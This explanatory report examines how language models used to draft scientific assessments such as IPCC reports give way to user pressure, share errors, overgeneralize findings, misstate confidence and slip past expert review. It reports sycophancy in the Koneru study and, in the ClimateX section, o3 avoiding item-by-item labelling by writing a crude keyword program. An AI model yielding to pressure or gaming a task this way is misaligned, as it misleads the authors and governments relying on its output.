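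When the team stated the clues as bare logic, Claude Opus 5 found the better solution in 96% of cases. When the team presented the same clues as laboratory reports, the model found the better solution in 27% of cases and chose the rival that fit textbook biology in 71%. After the team rewrote the reports so that biology no longer favored the rival, Claude Opus 5 found the better solution in 79% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 65% to 77% after the same change, but this difference could be due to chance.

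Relying on prior knowledge can be reasonable. A scientist would also doubt a surprising result, and Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that following the clues is better science. But an assessment author may receive a summary of recent papers that includes the model's expectations without indicating it. This would most affect findings that overturn an accepted view, which a new assessment exists partly to report.

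Claude Opus 5 found the better solution in 44% of cases when the team asked it to set out the problem formally, and in 92% when they also told it that two laboratories had run each experiment. So it may help to tell a model which studies are comparable before asking it what they show.

### When the user already has a view

A model can pick up authors' opinions from the way they phrase a request. In the five-week experiment on the Atlantic circulation, the scientists noticed that Gemini tended to give way when they pushed back, which researchers call sycophancy.

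The largest test on assessment material is *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers asked 19 open models whether very high, high, medium or low confidence was warranted for each of 770 claims from the fourth and fifth US National Climate Assessments. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the assessment authors' rating.

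The team tested every combination of four levels of evidence and four kinds of user, 16 conditions in all. They gave the model the claim alone, the claim with a description of the evidence, those two with a list of research gaps, or all three with the authors' explanation of their rating. The user was either neutral or pressed for a wrong answer by stating a belief, asking whether the model was sure, or citing other researchers.

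With a neutral user, more evidence generally improved accuracy, but pressure from the user could cancel this gain. When the models saw only the claim and the user cited other researchers, accuracy fell from 53% to 4% for Mistral-7B and from 51% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only from 32% to 28%, but it dropped to 15% when the user asked "are you sure?"

Under the appeal to other researchers, extra evidence protected some models and at first made others worse:

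| Model | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps as well | With the authors' explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 38% | 36% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 27% | 29% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 24% | 19% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27% | 17% | 12% | 47% |

For Llama and Gemma, a candid list of unknowns seems to have given the user's objection a basis. The last column is the most worrying, because the authors' explanation usually states their confidence in the same standard terms. Even Qwen2.5-32B, one of the largest models in the test, reached only 67% when given that text.

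Some of the apparent robustness is also misleading. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54% with or without pressure when it saw only the claim. A model that always answered "high" would get the same score, because 54% of the claims are rated "high".

The user always pushed for the wrong answer furthest from the correct one. For the 76% of claims with high or very high confidence, that answer was "low", so the study mostly tested whether a user could create doubt about well-supported findings. Testing for false consensus requires the opposite push, from medium or low to "very high", which the study applied to only 183 claims. A model that yields to one kind of pressure may well yield to the other, but the overall figures do not show that.

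All 19 models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and had to answer a single message with one letter. Koneru and colleagues did not test the leading models that an assessment author would probably use. Their results are a good reason to ask neutral questions, but they are only weak evidence of how often a current model would give way.

### Why several models are not several witnesses

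An author who doubts one model's summary might check it with two others. If all three agree, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models don't make mistakes independently.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, including most of the questions the vote got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models are both wrong, more accurate pairs agree more often. Better models may therefore be worse as independent checks on each other.

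Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 4.2%.

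Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading signals of truth and falsehood from their internal activity. With one method of reading these signals, the correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another method, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of each model in a pair mattered as much as the difference between them.

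Adding more models soon stops helping. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula for averages of correlated measurements shows how this can happen. If every pair has correlation ρ, n measurements are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.44, nine are equivalent to two, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.3.

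*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that leading language models with similar scores gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions on two hard tests. In two published studies that it reanalyzed, changing only the model changed the quantitative conclusions. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning that somebody should read the papers. Agreement is much weaker evidence, especially when all the models worked from the same abstracts.

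Human experts also share errors, because they attend the same conferences and read the same journals. But a panel can choose members from rival schools of thought and ask them to explain their reasoning.

### Whether panels press for consensus themselves

Critics were accusing the IPCC of hiding disagreement long before language models could write. Its 2007 report projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The range left out any future speed-up in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC thought the process was too poorly understood to quantify.

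In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that when an assessment sought consensus, readers would remember its numbers and overlook the more extreme outcomes on which its authors had not agreed. Consensus had been valuable when governments still doubted the basic science, they wrote, but fully exploring uncertainty had since become more important. They wanted assessments to give more room to evidence that models could not capture.

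Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the physical-science group, and four colleagues defended the report in a 2008 reply. The report's summary stated that larger rises were possible and that the authors could not give an upper bound. Much of the dispute is about whether a caveat in the text is enough when the headline range excludes the risk.

Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because they fear being accused of alarmism. The geographer Mike Hulme questioned whether an assessment needs consensus to have authority, and saw value in reporting disagreement openly.

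The case for consensus is largely political. Buck and colleagues say that a core function of the IPCC is to create an agreed account of climate science. In the UN climate negotiations, countries rarely reopen what they have already approved in an IPCC summary, so they can debate policy instead of the science. On this view, much of the value comes from the discussions through which hundreds of researchers reach a shared understanding.

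If panels lean toward agreement, a model's false consensus is not a new kind of fault. But authors usually argue before they agree, and anyone who loses the argument can insist on a caveat or later explain what the text left out. When a model hides a dispute in the first draft, the authors may never have that argument because they do not know the dispute exists. A panel that leans toward agreement is also less likely to look for the missing dissent.

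### Rival assessments and maps of disagreement

False consensus could also come from outside the IPCC. Buck and colleagues warn that groups with political or scientific agendas could use AI to write "shadow versions" of IPCC reports from the same literature. Some might appear during the review, with claims that the IPCC had ignored better AI-assisted work. Readers could then choose whichever version suited them. The paper presents this as a possibility, not a forecast, in the one of its four scenarios where people come to trust AI output more than human judgment.

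Two groups could publish rival assessments without fabricating any references. In the mulching example, one could report the vote count and the other the average of 1.3%, and both could cite all ten studies. If each presented its result as the settled view, readers would find two conflicting and false claims of consensus.

The same tools could instead make disagreement easier to find. Buck and colleagues suggest that anyone could use a trusted tool to check an assessment for omissions. They also ask whether each chapter team should produce its own AI version and justify where its judgment differs, though they expect authors might find this demanding and demoralizing.

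Models are better at detecting conflicts when that is their only task. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare a claim with each document separately instead of all at once. It found 90% of the conflicts in a benchmark of 2,293 claims, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. In a separate test, models reconsidered their answers after being told of conflicts in their sources. They corrected between 37% and 74% of their wrong answers and changed fewer than 4% of their right answers to wrong ones.

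These conflicts were often easier than those in science. More than half of the benchmark came from collections in which researchers had planted false statements, such as a wrong founding date for a university. On the real biomedical conflicts that Zhang and colleagues collected, models averaged 51%, although they read all the abstracts together and also had to name the type of conflict. A tool of this kind could give authors a list of disputes to examine, but a short list would not show that the literature is consistent.

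## Summaries that sound more certain than the evidence

Assessment authors have to report both what the studies show and how sure they are of it. A summary can misstate that certainty by dropping a single word. If "may reduce deaths" becomes "reduces deaths", every citation is still correct, but a government will mistake weak evidence for strong.

### The scales that panels use

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the IPCC's two scales.

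Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Author teams rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence should increase with more evidence and agreement. It isn't a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean, say, an 80% chance of being right.

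Likelihood is a probability. Teams use it when they can put numbers on the uncertainty about an event or a range of values:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they simply don't know.

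IPCC authors may state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming, as they did in 2021 with the finding that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. They may also omit the confidence level from a likelihood statement if their confidence is high or very high. Deleting the qualifier from a doubtful finding therefore puts it in the form that the IPCC uses for its firmest ones.

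Health panels that use GRADE rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias or imprecision, and occasionally raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. IPCC authors must explain their ratings in the chapter's "traceable account", but they have no fixed starting point or set list of reasons to lower a rating.

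Many medical reviews use standard wording to express GRADE ratings. In these reviews, a drug "reduces" deaths if the certainty of the evidence is high, "probably reduces" them if it is moderate, and "may reduce" them if it is low. A model tidying the prose could delete "probably" and so change the stated certainty from moderate to high.

### One IPCC finding, shortened

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. Its very likely range is 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end.

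| Shortened version | What the reader loses |
|---|---|
| The very likely range is 2°C to 5°C. | The weaker confidence in the upper end. A reader who knows the IPCC's rules would assume high confidence in both ends. |
| Climate sensitivity is 3°C. | The range. The true value could have up to a one-in-three chance of lying outside 2.5°C to 4°C. |
| The planet will warm by 3°C. | The conditions. The finding is about a doubling of carbon dioxide and its long-run effect, not a forecast for any date. |

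Losing the range is especially serious for planning, because unlikely outcomes can do the most damage. For that reason, Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report these extremes.

People also drop confidence terms. According to a list of corrections to the 2021 report, an example in its first chapter originally gave both ranges without confidence levels. The IPCC replaced it with the fuller wording.

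### Three separate faults

Overgeneralization, which stretches a result beyond what the study covered, is the easiest to detect, because anyone can compare the summary with its source.

A wrong confidence rating is harder to detect. If a model writes "high confidence" where the evidence supports only "medium", the sentence may match its source in every other respect. To catch the error, someone has to weigh the evidence, or at least compare the rating with one from experts.

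A model's wording can also be firmer than its internal certainty. For example, it might assign a 60% probability to an answer but introduce it with "clearly". Researchers can look for this mismatch by measuring signals inside the model or by asking it the same question many times.

Fixing one of these faults may not fix the others. For example, if a model is certain of a false claim and states it firmly, its wording matches its certainty but still misleads the reader.

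### How to score a confidence rating

A common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers group a model's answers by the confidence it stated, and compare that figure with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Contribution to the error |
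|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 70% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 60% | 30 | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 30% | 20 | 40% | 10 points | 2 points |

The calibration error is 12 percentage points. Most of it comes from the model's overconfidence in the first group, but its underconfidence in the last group also contributes.

A model can score well even if it can't distinguish strong findings from weak ones. Suppose experts rated 10 of 100 findings as very high confidence, 60 as high, 25 as medium and 5 as low. A model that labeled every finding "high" would match the experts on 60%. If it also assigned 60% confidence to each answer, its calibration error would be zero. But it would have overstated the experts' confidence in all 30 medium and low findings, where a government most needs the warning.

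Real tests can have this problem too, as Koneru and colleagues' test on US National Climate Assessments did, so it is worth checking a model's performance at each level separately.

### Broader claims than the study made

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries extended findings from the people studied to a whole group, changed past tense to present, or turned descriptions into recommendations.

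One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group, omitting the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The share was higher in the models' summaries, and it usually rose further when the researchers told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies:

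| Model | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one.

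They also compared three of the systems with experts who summarize research for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

Scientists often have good grounds to generalize, however, and changing "was common" to "is common" may mislead nobody. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source but did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. The models they tested date from March 2025 or earlier and varied widely. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

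The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when the model's temperature was set to 0 rather than 0.7, so a lower temperature may reduce overgeneralization as well as make summaries more consistent.

Newer systems still overstate results. Singha Roy and colleagues measured how research agents smooth over mixed evidence. They found that reports from 2026 systems repeatedly extended results beyond the setting that produced them, used phrases such as "definitively proves" for open questions, and combined separate results into claims that nobody had tested. One report took three methods that can each reduce the computation a model needs and concluded that using all three would keep a very large model fast.

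Asking which of two options was better seemed to make the problem worse, because the agents dropped qualifications to justify a choice. An assessment author who asks "Which adaptation measure works best?" may get the same result.

Instructions can help, even though the request for accuracy failed. The instruction that helped in the test by Singha Roy and colleagues was to match each claim to the evidence, which is more specific than "do not introduce any inaccuracies". It worked best when the models also had the full documents.

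How certain a summary sounds can depend as much on which parts of a paper the model reads as on how it writes. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate how strongly journal articles stated their main result in different sections. Except in the social sciences and humanities, articles tended to state it more cautiously in the discussion than in the abstract or conclusions. A tool that reads only abstracts may therefore start from a more confident version of a finding than the discussion gives.

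Models may also give general statements too much credence. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred unqualified general statements for reporting science, while people disliked them. This could help explain the overgeneralization that Peters and Chin-Yee found, but the link is unproven.

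### Rating the IPCC's own findings

For *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences with confidence labels from the IPCC's sixth assessment. In June 2023 they hid the labels of 300 sentences and asked three models to supply them. GPT-4 did best, getting 47% right after seeing four examples, compared with 36% for three volunteers who were not climate experts.

Lacombe and colleagues also turned the labels into scores, from 0 for low confidence to 3 for very high:

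| IPCC rating | IPCC score | GPT-4's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 |

GPT-4's overall average of 1.60 was close to the IPCC's 1.50, but only because it overrated weak findings and underrated strong ones. It correctly labelled 5 of the 50 low-confidence findings.

The test is rough. The dataset keeps only the label at the end of each sentence, but some sentences have two. In one sentence in the copy on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, the projection that monsoons will start later in some regions is marked "high confidence", but the dataset labels the whole sentence "medium". The models may also have memorized some answers. GPT-3.5 distinguished the levels about twice as well in the volume published before its training data ended as in the two published afterwards, although the volumes also cover different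 subjects.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), the same team repeated the test with newer models, including some that write out their reasoning before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7%, the best result without web search, and the weakest model scored 33.4%. The paper compares its results with the 25% expected from random guessing, but always answering "high" would have scored 33% on these sentences.

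A much smaller model trained on the remaining sentences did better than Gemini, at 53.7%. OpenAI's o3 declined to label the sentences one by one and eventually wrote a short keyword program that labeled a sentence "medium" if it contained "suggest" and "low" if it contained "unlikely". The program scored 40.7%, higher than the volunteers. None of these systems was given the studies behind the sentences, so their scores partly measure how well they picked up clues in the wording.

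Lacombe and colleagues then varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model also became more overconfident as the limit first increased.

They ran the same experiment on 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason, and it was 62.2% with the maximum amount of reasoning.

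The paper concludes that longer reasoning consistently harms calibration, a broader claim than its evidence supports. The experiment used one model, and accuracy on the IPCC sentences went up as well as down. With 300 sentences, each score also has a margin of error of five to six points. The safer conclusion is that more reasoning did not reliably help.

Search made a much larger difference, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models lack the right evidence more than they lack reasoning ability. But the IPCC's reports are online with their labels, and the paper describes no step to keep them out of the search results. Gemini may have looked up the answers, which it couldn't do for a new assessment because the labels wouldn't exist yet.

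### Wording and internal confidence

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether seven open models word their reasoning as firmly as their internal confidence would justify. For each step of reasoning they calculated

F = 1 − |D − C|

D is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how decisive the wording sounds. C is an estimate of internal confidence on the same scale. If D is 0.9 and C is 0.6, F is 0.7.

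The team estimated C in three ways. One used the model's internal activity, and another used the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. The third came from restarting the model ten times from the same point and counting how often it continued consistently. The three estimates often differed for the same text, so any claim about what a model "really" believes depends on the method.

The wording matched internal confidence poorly, and prompts that had helped other models mostly didn't help. Sometimes the wording was less firm than the internal confidence. On one set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B's decisiveness averaged 0.55, while estimates of its internal confidence ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. It answered only 11% of the questions correctly, so matching its wording to its internal confidence would have made its mostly wrong answers sound more certain.

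A model can be rightly confident in most steps and still reach a wrong answer, so the 11% is not directly comparable with the other figures. Gani and colleagues also used questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and law, and scored the models' reasoning instead of a finished summary. No one yet knows how often an assessment draft would have this fault.

### Needless hedging

Models can also sound less certain than they should. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers about language models. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind excluded them from the search, so the questions should have looked unanswered.

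When Zyskind asked for a yes or no, Astra answered that 98% of the questions were unstudied. It said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. More often, it acknowledged that a question was open but described earlier work as having answered most of it. The gap between yes-or-no and ordinary answers was at least 30 percentage points in all six systems.

The systems hedged, but they also overstated. They claimed 43 times that a cited paper fully or almost fully answered a question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When they checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34, so they could detect most of the errors they had made while writing.

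Overconfident summaries could distort the parts of an assessment that describe gaps in knowledge. A model might describe a question about heat deaths in West African cities as "partly addressed" when the cited studies cover other regions and outcomes. The phrase sounds cautious, but it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Better models alone may not solve this. Across 22 models, the more capable ones gave more accurate yes-or-no answers but had larger gaps between those answers and their ordinary prose. Building the answer from the model's separate judgment and its checks of the cited papers did help, and raised Astra's rate of plain statements from 8% to 95%. Asking the models to begin with their judgment helped much less, because their later sentences still made the question sound partly answered.

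Zyskind's main test covers only 40 questions from one field, and two AI models classified the answers. Still, it gives assessment authors a good reason to ask a model for a judgment and a draft separately and compare them.

Readers can misread a finding even when the draft uses the right likelihood term. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret these terms differently depending on how serious the outcome seems. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues found that people who read IPCC sentences assigned the terms probabilities much closer to 50% than the official ranges. Printing the numbers beside the words helped, so writing "very likely (90–100%)" in a summary is safer than using the term alone.

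### Whether a model can assign a confidence level

The IPCC's background paper for its *Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (2026) lists confidence and likelihood ratings among the things AI cannot do, because they require human judgment about the quality of evidence, the mechanisms, and expert knowledge that may not yet be published. According to the paper, the limits on the list come from how AI systems work, and gradual improvements are not expected to remove them. But the same paper lists "confidence calibration" as a task for small specialized models.

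Part of this is the empirical claim that a model's ratings would be worse than a panel's, and the tests so far give it some support. Without search, the best general model matched fewer than half of the IPCC's labels, and most models overrated weak findings. Al Khourdajie argues in an essay that current tools cannot appraise the quality of studies or weigh conflicting results, both of which the ratings require. The essay has no measurements, but its argument fits Polzak and colleagues' finding that models from early 2025 were not skeptical enough of weak medical studies.

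"Cannot" is still a stronger word than the evidence supports. In the IPCC test, Lacombe and colleagues showed models a sentence without the research behind it. They had no expert comparison group and acknowledge that even specialists might struggle with the task. Koneru and colleagues did supply evidence, but only to small models. Zyskind, and separately Singha Roy and colleagues, studied 2026 systems but did not ask them for IPCC ratings.

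A fairer test would use findings from an assessment that is not yet public. A model and a second group of experts would rate each finding from the same evidence, and researchers would compare both sets of ratings with the authors' ratings. If the model matched the authors on 55% of findings, that would be a good result if the second group matched them on 60%, but a poor one if the second group matched them on 90%.

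Even then, the test would measure agreement, not accuracy. Researchers can in principle check likelihood terms by counting how many of the outcomes that a panel called "very likely" happened, but they cannot check confidence levels this way. A model trained to reproduce a panel's ratings would also reproduce its mistakes.

The point about unpublished knowledge is partly right, since a model can't use what experts have not written down. But it is awkward for the IPCC, whose authors are supposed to explain the basis for each rating in the chapter. If a rating depends on something missing from the chapter, readers can't check it either.

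The rest of the claim is about who should assign confidence levels, which can't be settled by measuring accuracy. The IPCC defines a confidence level as an expression of the author team's judgment, so a model's rating would not be one, however accurate, just as a correct prediction of a court's verdict is not a verdict. Governments can also ask the authors to defend a rating before approving the summary.

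Authors could still use a model's confidence rating as a second opinion, but it is more useful if they see it after recording their own. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each author write down a rating before the discussion. They also warn that estimates can stay too close to earlier values. When the model's rating differs from the ones authors have already recorded, they have a reason to reread the evidence. If they start from a model's draft that includes a "high confidence" rating, their own ratings may stay too close to it.

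## Whether expert review catches these errors

Experts read every assessment draft before governments approve it, so many of a model's errors may never reach the final text. How many survive depends on how much of the draft people check and how often they recognize the errors in what they check. Most measurements of error detection come from journals and medicine, where researchers can plant errors and count how many reviewers find. The best evidence from an assessment is the detailed record of one famous mistake.

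### How many errors survive one review

Suppose a draft makes N statements, and a share e of them are wrong. Reviewers check a share c of the statements against the evidence and recognize a share d of the errors they check. The number of errors that survive is

N × e × (1 − c × d)

If a chapter has 1,200 statements and 5% of them are wrong, it contains 60 errors. Reviewers who check 20% of the statements and recognize 70% of the errors among them would catch 14% of all the errors (0.2 × 0.7), or about eight, and leave about 52 in the chapter.

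These rates are invented, but they help to show which improvements matter most:

| Review | Errors that survive (of 60) |
|---|---|
| One round, as above | 52 |
| One round that recognizes every error in the 20% it checks | 48 |
| Three independent rounds at the original rates | 38 |
| One round that checks every statement and recognizes 70% of the errors | 18 |

In this example, checking more of the text helps far more than checking the same part more carefully. Checking a statement means comparing it with its source, and a reviewer can read a whole chapter but do this for only a handful of sentences.

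The formula also assumes that authors fix every error that reviewers report. If they fixed only 80%, the number of surviving errors in the last row would rise from 18 to 26.

### Why later rounds find less

Three rounds reduce the errors to 38 only if each round checks a new random fifth of the text. Reviewers probably concentrate on the same parts, such as the headline findings. If all three rounds check the same 240 statements, about 48 errors remain, because nobody checks the other 960.

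Some errors are also harder to recognize than others. Suppose a draft contains 60 errors and reviewers check every statement, but 30% of the errors look right to every expert. The first round removes the other 42, and the remaining 18 survive any number of further rounds. If every error instead had a separate 70% chance of being found in each round, fewer than two would survive three rounds on average.

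A team can compare the errors found by two reviewers working separately to estimate how many both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, there were 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different errors, so about five remain. This estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to find the same easy errors.

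Random checks of a draft, like those of a list of excluded studies, can show a team whether it has a problem. If 1% of statements are wrong, checking 299 gives a 95% chance of encountering at least one error, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. Someone who recognizes only 70% of errors would need to check 427 statements to have the same chance of noticing one. If the team finds an error, it has reason to check the rest of the draft, because correcting the sampled statements doesn't fix errors elsewhere.

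### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

In the 1990s Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to publish and added eight weaknesses to it, with the authors' permission. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight, according to the team's abstract for the Peer Review Congress. Smith (1997) adds in a *BMJ* editorial, *Peer review*, that 16% of the reviewers spotted none.

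The trial, published in 1998, mainly tested whether hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports would improve the reviews. Neither made a significant difference. Reviewers who knew they were in a study also did no better than those who didn't, so reviewers making less effort when unobserved is unlikely to explain the low scores.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial, in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers each received three papers. The researchers had added nine major and five minor errors to each paper. On average, reviewers found roughly 30% of the major errors: 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

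Some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper identified this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context.

Training peer reviewers seems to help them catch only slightly more errors. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) found one trial of 418 reviewers that measured error detection. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

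Planted errors may differ from natural ones, but reviewers don't seem to do better with real papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials.

An IPCC draft has many more reviewers than a journal article, which should help. If each reviewer had an independent 30% chance of finding an error, ten reviewers together would find about 97% of the errors. But the reviewers are volunteers, and some passages attract few comments. Citation errors may also be harder to find than the planted errors. A reviewer can usually spot a flawed method by reading the paper, but has to open another document to see that a source doesn't support a sentence.

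### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

The IPCC's best-known error shows that reviewers can notice a problem without getting it fixed. In 2007 the volume on climate impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, and perhaps sooner, if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this, projecting that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometers by the same year. The IPCC expressed regret for the error in January 2010, nearly three years after publication.

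The InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, then examined the IPCC's procedures. The IPCC had kept the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so the council could trace what had happened. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none of their comments were critical. On the second draft, two of the 12 expert comments concerned the false statement.

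In one comment, the ecologist David Saltz pointed out the contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors wrote in their notes that they had missed the chance to clarify this, and they left the text unchanged. In the other, Hayley Fowler, then at Newcastle University, wrote that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya seemed to be growing, and she suggested papers to read. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers and would consider them for the final version.

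India's government also objected to the conclusion in the draft Summary for Policymakers and asked the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. They removed the material from the summary, but the claim stayed in the chapter.

The council blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully, and the Review Editors for not making sure they did. According to Scientific American's *Shades of "Gray Literature"*, Harold Shapiro, the economist who chaired the review, suggested that the volume of comments may have overwhelmed the people involved, though he called this only an inference. The chapter on Asia had received 1,550 comments, and the whole assessment about 90,000.

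Checking the citation might not have exposed the error, because the chapter cited a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation group, that did give the 2035 date. WWF had taken the date from a magazine article. To see the problem, someone had to ask where WWF got the date, or know enough about glaciers to find it absurd.

The council also found that authors expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence, including a widely quoted claim that crop yields in Africa might fall by 50%. Overconfident statements can therefore pass expert review even when people write the draft.

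The council recommended that Review Editors summarize the most significant comments after each round to make them harder to overlook. Authors would reply in detail to those comments and would not reply in writing to purely editorial ones. Authors must still respond to every comment, and in the sixth assessment the physical-science volume alone received 78,007.

According to the IPCC's background paper, technical support units now check drafts with plagiarism software and may add detectors for AI-written text. Comparing every sentence with its source is not clearly part of their job, or that of the chapter scientists and Review Editors. Plagiarism software would miss a false sentence if its wording were original.

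### Fabricated references that reviewers passed

Fabricated references in published papers can be used to test expert review without planting errors, because reviewers have already missed them. In January 2026 the company GPTZero reported about 100 in roughly 50 of the papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Those papers were about 1% of the total accepted, and several experts had reviewed each one. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* (2026) treats such cases as evidence that even top conferences can't reliably catch fabricated references.

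Rao and Callison-Burch cite an analysis by Ansari (2026) that found several wrong details in every fabricated reference it examined from the conference. Looking up almost any of those details would have raised doubts, so the reviewers probably didn't check them.

In the computational linguistics papers that Sakai and colleagues examined, the median reference list had 39 entries. If one entry in a list that long is false, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 13% chance of checking it. With three reviewers working independently, the chance that at least one of them checks it is 34%. In about two-thirds of the papers with confirmed fabrications, the software had flagged only one or two references as suspicious, so most of the lists probably looked normal.

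Sakai and colleagues also say that reviewers must read many papers on unfamiliar topics and may be penalized for lateness. They think only a reviewer who knows the cited work well is likely to notice a fabricated reference. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference they studied, the main proceedings and companion volume together contained 105 papers with fabricated references, so the problem was not confined to workshops.

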